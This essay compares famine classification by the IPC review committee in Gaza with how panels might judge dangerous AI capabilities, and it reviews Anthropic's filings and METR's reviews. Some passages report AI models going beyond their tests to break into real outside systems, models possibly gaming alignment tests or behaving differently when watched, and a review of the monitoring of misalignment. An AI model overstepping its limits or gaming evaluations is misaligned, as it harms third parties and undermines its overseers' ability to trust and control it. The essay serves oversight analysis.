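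On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its progress until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

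The day before, Anthropic had published a system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company judged in the card that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

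The system card contains something like what the IPC calls a current classification, and the filing contains something like what it calls a projection. Anthropic uses one threshold for both, because its policy counts a doubling that it can "observe or expect".

Anthropic has a good reason to count expectations. Scores on capability tests rise only after the research behind new models is finished, so a company that waited for them would act late, much as death counts come late in a famine. The observed speed-up was also already close to the line, since METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private August figures.

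But the filing lacks the details that make an IPC projection useful. An IPC famine projection names the area and the months. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen more of the evidence, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from passing on the company's forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the removed material could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but the public cannot check the forecast now and has no date on which to check it later.

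Merging the two kinds of finding also makes it less clear what should happen next. For example, Anthropic's rule requiring outside reviews applies when a Risk Report covers a model past the AI-research threshold. Anthropic has now met the threshold without naming a model that is past it, so it is unclear whether the rule applies. The company's plans for this stage include outside review of its Risk Reports anyway, along with detailed logging of its AI development and more ambitious security research.

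The plans do not include a pause. But Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models twenty days after the filing so that safety and security measures could keep up.

### What a panel would need from a threshold

A panel applying a phrase such as "significantly help" would have to decide what the phrase meant while judging whether the model fitted it. A developer that the panel ruled against could fairly object that the panel had invented the standard. Someone therefore has to name the outcomes and set the cut-offs before the panel sees a model, and the developer should not do this alone.

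The numbers would be partly arbitrary, as they are for famine. Nothing special happens to a population when child malnutrition goes from 29% to 31%. A cut-off is useful mainly because people agreed on it before they knew which places would be above it. Given Lumey's criticism, it would also be wise to state the setting each number was made for and its review date. An AI threshold that compares a model with the tools of 2021 should probably have an expiry date.

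Anthropic's AI-research threshold could be adapted for a panel's use. It already specifies two outcomes: a doubling in the pace of progress and a substantial contribution from automation. The first has a number, although the companies would still need to agree on how to measure the pace. The second has neither a number nor a method, so a panel would need a way to separate automation's contribution from the effect of extra staff and chips, and a minimum share that counts as "substantial".

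The panel would also need grades of certainty, and the IPC's two would carry over fairly well. One would cover cases where evaluators have measured every outcome, and the other would cover cases where they have had to infer one. AI also needs a label that the famine system lacks, "not ruled out", because AI companies often ask whether they can rule a capability out, while famine analysts look for positive evidence that a famine exists. "Not ruled out" is a reasonable basis for holding a model back during further tests, but it is weaker than a finding that the model has the capability, and the public should be able to tell which finding the panel has made.

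Findings about the future would need to be labelled separately, either as projections with a date or as risks with a triggering event. Under this scheme, Anthropic would have reported in November that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold, that the evidence for this was uncertain, and that the company projected a doubling in the pace of progress by a particular month. When that month came, the panel could ask for the figures and check the projection.

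## How the committee reasoned about Gaza in August 2025

In August 2025 the committee concluded, with reasonable evidence, that Gaza Governorate, the part of the Gaza Strip that includes Gaza City, had been in famine between 1 July and 15 August. The committee had telephone surveys on hunger and arm measurements on malnutrition, but no measurement of deaths for that period.

Israel's government rejected the finding the day it came out, asked the IPC to retract it five days later (Reuters, 2025), and published a long technical critique in September.

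### Hunger

The main evidence on food came from a telephone survey, which the committee calls Source 1. Interviewers drew phone numbers at random from a list of 320,000 households, about 80% of those in the Strip. They contacted 1,579 households in July and completed interviews with 1,004, roughly half of them in Gaza Governorate.

One set of questions, the Household Hunger Scale, measures how often a family has had no food in the house, gone to bed hungry or gone a whole day and night without eating. Scores run from 0 to 6, and the IPC treats a 5 or 6 ("very severe" hunger) as a sign of Phase 5. In Gaza Governorate, 36% of households scored 5 or 6 and another 37% scored 4. The analysis team weighed these results against its other evidence and estimated that 30% of households were in Phase 5, above the famine cut-off of 20%.

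Other answers supported the same conclusion. In the governorate, 28% of households had begged because they lacked food, and 15% had searched through rubbish for something to eat. The IPC Famine Review Committee also reported that 87% had poor diets, but that figure is weaker than it looks because it uses the higher cut-off of 28 on the food consumption score, which is meant for diets rich in sugar and oil. The committee noted elsewhere in the report that oil had become rare in Gaza, and in Yemen it had preferred the lower cut-off of 21. It also checked the Gaza results at lower cut-offs, but only in the annex.

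The food supply figures were consistent with the survey. No food entered the Strip between 2 March and 19 May 2025, and deliveries from May to July fell short of the 62,000 tonnes a month the committee took as the minimum. According to one model it used, the available food came to 1,394 kilocalories per person per day, about two-thirds of what people need.

*Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), the Israeli critique, gives a much higher figure of 2,106 kilocalories for July. COGAT, the Israeli military body that coordinates aid into Gaza, published the paper with the foreign ministry. The figure is an average for food that crossed the border, but UN tracking data showed that hungry crowds or armed groups took much of the UN's food on the way. An adequate average would therefore not rule out extreme hunger among people who could not reach the food.

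COGAT's better point about food concerns a second telephone survey, Source 2, which covered 350 households in the governorate. By COGAT's account, only 12% of them reported very severe hunger, compared with 36% in the first survey. With samples of this size, chance cannot explain such a gap. The committee rated both surveys equally reliable but put only the first survey's figure in its main text.

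The committee had reasons to prefer the first survey, which used more measures, gave more consistent results and had been running since late 2023. It also advised aid agencies to check that their Arabic translations of the hunger questions matched, so the questions may have differed slightly between the two surveys. Pooling the surveys gives about 26%, which is still above the cut-off. The finding on food therefore probably holds, but the main text, and not only the annex, should have included the fact that one of the two surveys fell below the cut-off.

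### Malnutrition

Nobody had been able to carry out a population survey of malnutrition in Gaza during the war, so the committee relied on screenings at vaccination sites, feeding programmes and clinics. Health workers measured around each child's upper arm with a tape. A child between six months and five years old counts as acutely malnourished if that measurement is less than 12.5 centimetres.

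The IPC's famine cut-off is 15% for arm measurements (MUAC) and 30% for weight and height. The arm cut-off is lower because arm measurements generally identify fewer children as malnourished. To check that the 15% cut-off suited Gaza, the committee used a 2019 study by Leidman and colleagues that compared the two methods in surveys from around the world. In the Middle Eastern surveys, the typical rate by weight and height was 1.9 times the rate by arm measurement. Dividing 30% by 1.9 gives just under 16%, close to the IPC's 15%.

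Under IPC rules, a rate above 15% means that malnutrition is at Phase 4 or Phase 5. Analysts must choose between them by looking at food, disease, health care and whatever they know about how the two methods compare locally. In Gaza Governorate, the rate had passed 15% by the end of July, and the committee chose Phase 5.

The trend in malnutrition was a large part of the committee's case. The committee fitted a curve to the screening results from May to July and found that malnutrition was doubling about every four weeks. If nothing changed, more than half of the governorate's young children would be acutely malnourished by the end of September.

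The committee also expected that by 15 August more than 40% of the pregnant and breastfeeding women screened in each area it assessed would be malnourished. It wrote that, in its experience, a rate of around 40% usually goes with Phase 5 malnutrition in children. Yet in Deir al-Balah, further south, the rate among women had already passed 40% in July while the rate among children was 9%, well short of Phase 5. The committee attributed the women's condition to adults going without food so that children could eat. That is plausible, but it makes the women's rate a poor guide to the children's.

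### Deaths

In the World Peace Foundation's *How Many People Have Died of Famine in Gaza?*, Alex de Waal, the foundation's executive director, puts the population of Gaza Governorate at about 937,000. The famine cut-off of two deaths a day per 10,000 people therefore works out as

937,000 ÷ 10,000 × 2 ≈ 187 deaths a day,

or about 5,600 a month, leaving out people killed by weapons. Before the war, roughly nine people a day would have died in a population of this size.

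In mid-August, the Gaza health ministry was reporting about six deaths a day from malnutrition across the whole Strip. Even if all six had been in Gaza Governorate, the true number would have had to be about 31 times as high to reach the famine cut-off for deaths.

The committee had several arguments for a much higher number:

- **Missed deaths.** The ministry's count comes from health facilities, so it misses many people who die at home. It also misses people whose recorded cause of death is an infection or a wound that they might have survived if they had been well fed.
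- **The recent rise.** The ministry had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition by 15 August, and the pace had picked up sharply in July. De Waal's figures show how sharply: of 269 such deaths recorded by 20 August, 204 had occurred since the start of July.
- **Disease and health care.** Only half of Gaza's 36 hospitals were even partly working. In July, 43% of young children had diarrhoea, and patients with diabetes could not rely on getting insulin.
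- **Earlier surveys.** Household surveys had found that the ministry's figures missed a large share of deaths earlier in the war.
- **Past famines.** Extreme malnutrition combined with disease and a collapsed health system has historically led to very high death rates.

From all this the committee inferred that deaths had already passed the famine cut-off in Gaza Governorate. It did not estimate the actual rate.

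Each argument supports the claim that the official count was too low, but none shows that it was 31 times too low. De Waal writes that counts of this kind miss the true toll "by an order of magnitude or more". A tenfold undercount would mean 60 deaths a day, about a third of the number required.

The committee cites earlier surveys that found a death rate of about one per 10,000 people a day between October 2023 and January 2025. That is about half the famine threshold, but it includes people killed in the fighting, so it is weaker evidence of famine than it seems. According to de Waal, one of these surveys estimated 8,540 extra deaths from causes other than violence over the whole period, which comes to less than 0.1 per 10,000 people a day.

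The committee's conclusion therefore has to rest mainly on the argument from past famines. FEWS NET reached the same conclusion about Gaza in a separate analysis, which de Waal quotes as reasoning that deaths usually pass the famine threshold within 4 to 12 weeks after malnutrition passes its own. If malnutrition passed its threshold some time in July, deaths would have followed between the end of July and late October. The committee said this had already happened by 15 August, which is near the early end of that range.

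The report is also a little unclear about who made the famine finding. In the summary table, the committee writes that the analysts stopped at "at least" Phase 4 because they could not reach a conclusion about deaths. But in the conclusions, it treats famine as the analysts' own classification and calls it plausible. The first account fits better with the rest of the report, and it would mean that the committee made the finding itself, as it had in Pibor.

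### The neighbouring areas

The committee reached different conclusions about the areas around Gaza Governorate, and the comparison shows which evidence mattered most.

| Area | Very severe hunger in July | Child malnutrition (by arm) | Deaths | Finding for 1 July to 15 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza Governorate | 36% | Above 15%, doubling every 4 weeks | Inferred to be above the cut-off | Famine with reasonable evidence |
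| North Gaza | 28% | Too little evidence | No finding | Not classified |
| Deir al-Balah | 33% | 9%, doubling every 6 weeks | Judged to be below the cut-off | Emergency, with famine projected |
| Khan Younis | 22% | Below 15%, expected to reach 19% by the end of September | Judged to be below the cut-off | Emergency, with famine projected |

The committee did not classify North Gaza, although it thought conditions there were at least as bad as in Gaza Governorate. The IPC's rules require clear evidence on two outcomes, and the committee had it on one at most. The analysts estimated that 40% of households in North Gaza were in Catastrophe, a higher share than in Gaza Governorate, but the telephone survey had reached only 94 households in North Gaza, just over the IPC's minimum of 90. There was also too little screening data to classify malnutrition.

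Deir al-Balah had nearly as much very severe hunger as Gaza Governorate, and its death records were just as poor. But the committee concluded, "based on expert judgement", that deaths there had not yet passed the cut-off. The main difference between the two places was the rate of child malnutrition.

The committee projected famine in both southern governorates by the end of September. It extended the malnutrition curves and accepted the analysts' assumptions that the fighting would go on as in July and that aid would improve only modestly. While it was working, Israel approved commercial food deliveries on 5 August, and reports emerged on 8 August of a plan to take over Gaza City. The committee thought that the deliveries would make little difference and that the plan would make matters worse.

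The committee had projected famine in Gaza before. In March 2024, in a review published by the IPC (2024), it called famine in the north "imminent" and expected it by May. That June, the committee found that the evidence did not support a famine classification. COGAT sees a pattern of false alarms. The committee replied in December 2025, in the IPC's *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025), that a warning has worked if it prompts people to prevent a famine.

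That is reasonable, but it makes a projection very hard to prove wrong. To tell a successful warning from a mistaken one, someone would have to show that the aid followed the warning. In 2025, supplies began to increase in early August, after an IPC alert on 29 July but before the famine finding on 22 August.

### What converged

"Convergence of evidence" is the IPC's term for weighing several imperfect sources together. This method worked best for food. What people said on the telephone, what they did to get food and how much food entered the Strip were different kinds of evidence that mostly agreed, so one bad survey would not have overturned the conclusion.

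The committee had one main source on malnutrition, the screenings, and used all its other evidence to interpret them. It relied on expert judgement to decide whether a rate above 15% meant Phase 4 or Phase 5, and whether the screenings were more likely to overstate or understate malnutrition.

The committee relied almost entirely on judgement for its finding on deaths. Because malnutrition was rising exponentially, it inferred that deaths were too. In Deir al-Balah, where malnutrition was lower, it inferred that deaths were also lower. It therefore in effect used the arm measurements twice, as evidence of malnutrition and as the main basis for its conclusion about deaths.

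This weakens the safeguard of requiring three separate outcomes. If the arm measurements from Gaza were wrong, two of the three outcomes were in doubt. A panel would face the same problem if it inferred what an AI model could do in the real world from its score on a laboratory test, because a flaw in the test would affect both conclusions.

The committee's approach also has a strong defence. If the IPC required a measured death rate, an army could prevent a finding of famine by keeping surveyors out.

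### The objection to the cut-off

On the day of the finding, Israel's foreign ministry falsely accused the IPC of halving its standard from 30% to 15%. The BBC's live coverage included denials from the IPC and from de Waal, who said that "the process and thresholds have NOT changed". The IPC has accepted arm measurements for famine classifications since 2019 and used them in South Sudan in 2020 and Sudan in 2024.

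COGAT dropped this claim in September and made a better one, that a malnutrition rate of 15% by arm circumference is much easier to reach than 30% by weight and height. It found that the ratio of 1.9 in the Leidman study came from only nine surveys in Jordan, Iraq and Yemen. The ratio was 1.28 for Jordan, 1.33 for Yemen and 0.68 for Iraq. COGAT argues that Jordan is the best match for Gaza, partly because many Jordanians are of Palestinian origin. A ratio of 1.3 would put the arm circumference cut-off at about 23%.

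In its December statement, the committee confirmed that it had used nine surveys and divided one median by the other. It acknowledged that other methods could give somewhat different ratios, but did not publish those ratios. It stood by 15% as the IPC's default, which it had applied in every Gaza review since March 2024.

Neither ratio deserves much confidence. According to COGAT, the median malnutrition rates in the nine surveys were 2.28% by weight and height and 1.23% by arm circumference. The children were fairly well nourished, so a ratio taken from them is a poor guide to a population where 15% or 30% are malnourished. COGAT also cites an earlier paper in which two of the same researchers advised against converting one measure into the other, and if they are right, 23% has no better basis than 15%.

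COGAT's global figures are harder to dismiss. Of the 882 surveys in the Leidman study, 15 passed the 30% cut-off by weight and height, while 95 passed the 15% cut-off by arm circumference, so the two cut-offs are clearly not equivalent. The committee answers that it never uses the arm cut-off alone. It applied the same 15% in its earlier Gaza reviews without finding Phase 5 malnutrition. That is a fair answer, but it means that a famine finding depends less on the cut-off than the phrase "famine threshold" suggests, and that the rest depends on how the experts read the context.

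How the two measures compare among children in Gaza remains unresolved. The committee wrote in August that no local survey data existed. COGAT points to a survey in which 4.0% of children were malnourished by arm circumference and 3.8% by weight and height, which would make the ratio about one. The December statement contains no explanation of why the committee could not use the survey.

The dispute may matter less than it appears. If malnutrition was doubling every four weeks, the governorate would have gone from 15% to 23% in about two and a half weeks, so using COGAT's cut-off would only have delayed the finding. It matters more whether malnutrition was really rising that fast.

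### The objection to the sampling

COGAT argues that the screenings were bound to exaggerate malnutrition. Health workers did many of them at or near clinics that also treat malnourished children, and parents are more likely to bring a child who looks thin. COGAT cites IPC guidance from June 2025 that rules out data from monitoring sites based in health facilities. According to COGAT, the IPC replied on 30 August that these were community screenings, held around hospitals because people considered those places relatively safe.

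The committee agreed in December that parents of malnourished children might be more likely to have them screened, which would make the measured rate too high. But it saw stronger reasons to think that the true rate was probably higher than the screenings showed. Screenings usually leave out children who are already being treated, and many of the children measured were getting extra food from feeding programmes that others did not get.

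Both sides are reasoning about biases that nobody has measured. The committee's case seems somewhat stronger, because leaving out known cases must lower the rate, while the effect of parents' choices is a guess. But the committee cannot say how much the errors differ, and when a rate is not far above a cut-off, a small error could change whether it passes.

A related objection is about which measurements the committee used. The annex to its August report covered about 7,500 children screened in July. On 8 August, the agencies working on nutrition in Gaza published a fuller set, which covered more than 15,700 children and gave a rate of 12.2%, below the cut-off. The IPC then explained that the committee's graphs used another version, received on 12 August.

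COGAT compared the versions and found that some results had moved. One aid group, Juzoor, had screened 5,450 children, all originally listed under the second half of July. The later version listed 3,558 of them, with a malnutrition rate of only about 6%, under the first half. This made the first half look better and the rise in the second half look steeper. COGAT also found that one group's result for late July came from just 12 children, although IPC rules require at least 200, and that the committee had not adjusted the figures for age.

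In December, the committee explained in general terms that the database changes almost daily because aid groups upload their records late, and that it had asked for results in half-month blocks sorted by the date of measurement. That could explain why the Juzoor results changed. The committee described the differences as minor and kept its classification. It did not address the 12 children or the adjustment for age.

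Later figures raise a further doubt. HR Voices' *Updated Gaza data shows famine claims likely inflated by UN-backed monitor* reports that the governorate's malnutrition rate was 11.9% for July as a whole and 11.8% for August. The July figure is less damaging than it looks, because if malnutrition was doubling every four weeks, an average of 11.9% would mean roughly 14% in the second half of the month and more than 15% on its last day.

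The August figure is a bigger problem, because on the committee's curve malnutrition should have roughly doubled by then. The extra food that began to arrive early in the month may have stopped the rise. Or the rise may never have been as steep as the curve suggested, since the committee had fitted it to a few months of results from a changing mix of sites. The published figures do not show which explanation is right.

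### The objection about deaths

COGAT estimates that a famine in Gaza City would have killed 100 to 200 people a day, which agrees with the calculation above. It asks how so many deaths could go unseen in a territory with a working health ministry and hundreds of foreign aid workers, where, as it points out, Hamas had every reason to publicise the deaths.

It also disputes that deaths were accelerating. The ministry began publishing daily figures on 20 July, and from then until 15 August the reported number of malnutrition deaths stayed about level. The committee described a rapid rise in July. Both descriptions could be accurate if the number jumped in July and then levelled off. But some of the jump may have come from closer counting, and a level count is weak evidence of an exponential rise.

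COGAT then cites surveys that the committee itself had used. A telephone survey in the spring of 2024 recorded 42 deaths among 5,707 people, a rate of 0.55 per 10,000 people per day, including violent deaths. A survey of Médecins Sans Frontières staff and their families found a rate of 0.41, with about a quarter of it from causes other than injury. Neither rate is close to the famine threshold of two. The committee's answer, in its August report, is that no survey properly covered the last six weeks, when malnutrition rose fastest. This is a good reply to the claim that the surveys disprove a famine, but it leaves the committee without survey evidence for one.

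The December statement doesn't explain how the committee inferred the death rate, so the fullest reply comes from de Waal, who had addressed most of these arguments before COGAT's paper appeared. He points out that infectious disease causes the most deaths in most famines, and that these deaths are rarely counted as malnutrition deaths. He also objects to the fixed cut-off, as he did with de Zwarte and Lumey. If the IPC had set it at four times the normal death rate, 36 deaths a day in the governorate would have met it, but the committee had to apply the existing rule.

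De Waal is more confident because FEWS NET reached the same conclusion. A second group of analysts followed the same reasoning and accepted it, which is useful. But FEWS NET had no direct measurement of deaths either, so its agreement adds little evidence about how many people died.

COGAT's most awkward comparison is with Somalia. A survey there in July 2022 measured malnutrition at 24.9% by weight and height and deaths at 1.69 a day per 10,000, both a little under the famine cut-offs. In a review dated that December, the committee declined to endorse the analysts' classification. In Gaza Governorate, the committee found famine without a measured death rate. The rules allow the uncomfortable result that a place with good data can narrowly miss a famine finding while a place without good data can get one.

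A household survey covering July and August would have settled much of the argument. De Waal says Israel would not allow the surveys the IPC had been requesting since December 2023, while COGAT says the IPC never applied to bring in staff for one. According to the committee, aid organisations had prepared a full survey during the ceasefire in early 2025, but fighting resumed on 18 March before they could carry it out.

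## What evidence could converge on a dangerous AI capability

An AI panel would have more kinds of evidence than the famine committee had in Gaza. Evaluators can run automated tests, set a model long tasks, ask experts to probe it, measure how much it helps beginners, look at how the developer's own staff use it, and study incidents. But the developer is involved in producing nearly all of this evidence, so several sources can be wrong for the same reason.

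### Automated tests

An automated test, or benchmark, is a set of problems that a computer can mark. In ExploitGym, for example, a model reads descriptions of 898 real software flaws and must turn each flaw into a working attack. Benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds under fixed conditions. They are easy to repeat, so evaluators can compare many models on one scale.

Faults in a benchmark often make a model look weaker than it is. ExploitGym's creators estimate that only 60–70% of the software flaws in the benchmark allow the required kind of attack, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore took 65% as the highest possible score. On that basis, a model that scores 50% has solved about 77% of the solvable problems.

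Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether its training just taught it to game them.

Developers run many of these tests themselves, including some that outsiders designed, and publish the scores when they release a model. The security company Irregular built one of the cyber benchmarks in Epoch's review, but Epoch took the scores from documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

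The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has built its own cyber tests since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on multi-step attack simulations. According to Epoch, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it in any attempt. Anthropic had not released the model to the public, so AISI still needed the company's cooperation to test it.

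### Long tasks

Real work, including real attacks, takes hours or days and involves setbacks, so evaluators also give models long tasks to do on their own. METR summarises the results as a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

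If that pace continues, in a year the testers will need tasks that take people about 270 hours. To measure that time, they would have to pay skilled people to spend nearly seven working weeks on each attempt.

METR designs the tasks and does the scoring, so this evidence depends less on developers than most evidence does. But tasks with checkable answers are tidier than most real work, which probably makes models look more useful than they are. Also, the November results cover public models, while a panel would often need to judge an unreleased one.

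### Experts and beginners

In expert probing, specialists spend hours or days trying to elicit a model's best performance. They can discover abilities that nobody thought to test for, but the result depends on who they are, how hard they try and what they compare the model with.

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave some organisations early access to Mythos Preview to secure their software, produced a lot of evidence of this kind. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers. The lead maintainer of curl, a widely used code library, was unimpressed because the model found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Both could be right, because curl may have had few flaws left to find. Experts had audited it unusually heavily, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it.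 Anthropic chose the participants and offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models.

A trial with beginners comes closer to measuring what the biology thresholds describe. Researchers randomly assign people to use either the model or only a search engine, then compare how many in each group complete a task. In the earlier example of the biology students, the model raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, but with 100 people in each group, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 27 points. Trials also take months, and for safety researchers must use harmless tasks that only resemble the dangerous ones.

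Recruitment can also distort such trials. METR (2026) compared how fast experienced software developers worked with and without AI, but a growing number declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. This probably excluded many of the people AI helps most, making its benefit look too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It believed that AI was speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. A trial with beginners could have the same problem as fewer people agree to join the group without AI.

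An outside group can run a trial like this on a public model, but would need the developer's help to find out what the model could do without its safeguards.

### Use inside the company

Thresholds for automated AI research are about the developer's own work, so much of the best evidence comes from inside the company. This evidence includes staff surveys, records of how much code AI writes, and measures of how fast new models improve.

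Surveys are the weakest of these kinds of evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that they voted with emoji and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Previous METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for basic details, such as what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

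Even accurate answers would not show how fast the company is moving. Suppose a researcher spends half their time writing code and half deciding what to try and interpreting results. An AI that made the coding instant would at most double their output. The discussion of a model by Kwa, a METR researcher, is partly about this kind of bottleneck.

Cotra, who also works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, has worked through the problem from the other end. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster researchers must work for a company's AI to improve twice as fast:

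1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
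3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure must be higher still. Cotra settles on about ten.

Ten is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems. Different assumptions could have produced a much higher or lower number, and Cotra calls the figure very uncertain.

### Incidents

An incident can show that a model is able to do something outside the artificial limits of a test. The absence of incidents is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability, since people may not have tried to use it or may not have looked for incidents.

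In AISI's cyber tests of Claude Mythos 5, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published the incident itself, so the public did not have to rely on the developer to learn about it.

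However, the developer usually holds the records, and the number of incidents it finds depends on where it looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It came across the fourth only in August, after assembling more transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged, but found no more cases as serious.

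The four cases also had a common cause. The same partner company built all the tests, and a configuration mistake connected the models to the internet after they had been told they were offline. The cases are good evidence that the models could break into real systems, but they should not count as four separate pieces of evidence about how often models would do so elsewhere.

### Why the errors must be independent

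Suppose a panel thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a test sets off an alarm for 60% of models with the ability and 20% of models without it, an alarm triples those odds, because it is three times as likely when the model has the ability as when it does not.

With three such findings, each wrong for its own reasons, the odds change like this:

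1 : 9 → 3 : 9 → 9 : 9 → 27 : 9

The final odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. Now suppose all three findings repeat one underlying fact. The developer reports a benchmark score, an outside reviewer cites it, and an expert forms an opinion after reading it. The panel has learned only one thing, so the odds should triple only once, to 3 to 9, or 25%. If two findings share a fact and the third is separate, the probability is 50%.

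Agreement between independent alarms is stronger evidence than a single alarm because they are unlikely to all be false at once. Suppose each alarm has a 20% chance of going off for a harmless model and a 60% chance for a dangerous one. If the three alarms are independent, all of them would go off 0.8% of the time for a harmless model (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) and 21.6% of the time for a dangerous one (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), which is 27 times as often. If they always go off together, the figures are 20% and 60%, and the ratio is three, the same as for a single alarm.

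The same applies to reassuring results. In this example, a clean result, meaning no alarm, occurs 40% of the time with a dangerous model and 80% of the time with a harmless one, so it halves the odds that the model is dangerous. Three independent clean results would lower the panel's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to about 1.4%, but three that share every error would lower it only to about 5%. Shared errors matter here because a developer's case for release often consists of several reassuring results.

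One company usually supplies all of the evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied substantially on the company's own research tests, its own monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of its own staff. If a developer runs its tests on a weak version of a model, or allows it too little computing time, every score will be too low. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges.

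Adding more organisations does not necessarily solve this. Two evaluators who run the same benchmark share its faults. A single evaluator can get two sources that are likely to fail in different ways by combining a benchmark with a search of real incidents. A panel should ask what would make each source wrong, and whether the same thing would make the others wrong.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case

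METR has carried out the two reviews closest to what a panel would do. The first, published in October 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. The review covered how models tend to behave as well as what they can do, so it was broader than a capability finding.

Anthropic's argument in the August Risk Report was a chain of eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it already knew about would do little harm, and that it would probably catch or limit much of the rest.

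One of the eight is a good example of convergence. Anthropic considered it "very unlikely" that its models had severe misalignment that was both widespread and undetected. It gave four arguments, two of which made this "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger conclusion, but only if they are reasonably independent. Two of the four drew on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and on its assessment of the current ones. If its methods cannot detect some kind of misalignment, they could have missed it in both the earlier and the current models.

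Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models or examine the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments, and none affected their conclusions.

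They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose.

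In Yemen, the famine committee rejected a result that followed the rules. METR did roughly the reverse when it accepted a result but found the argument for it inadequate. An AI panel should also be able to judge a conclusion separately from the argument for it, because a conclusion that holds only while models are weak may no longer hold after the next release.

The committee had the raw survey data, which gave it much better access than METR's reviewers had. A reviewer who sees only the developer's report can spot gaps in the reasoning but will rarely find out that a number is wrong.

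### METR's measurement of acceleration

METR had far more to work with in its second review, which studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff had access from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the review took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. That is around 1,100 hours, roughly three times what the five members of a famine review would spend.

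METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which included training measurements, computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's figures for what they could do.

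The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast that score rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
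| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The interval around the main estimate covers only uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the second row better shows how much anyone could conclude from the benchmarks alone. METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Either the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

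Inside access to unreleased models made a lasting change of pace more plausible. Mowshowitz argues that someone who saw only the public models could attribute the change to a single jump with the Mythos models.

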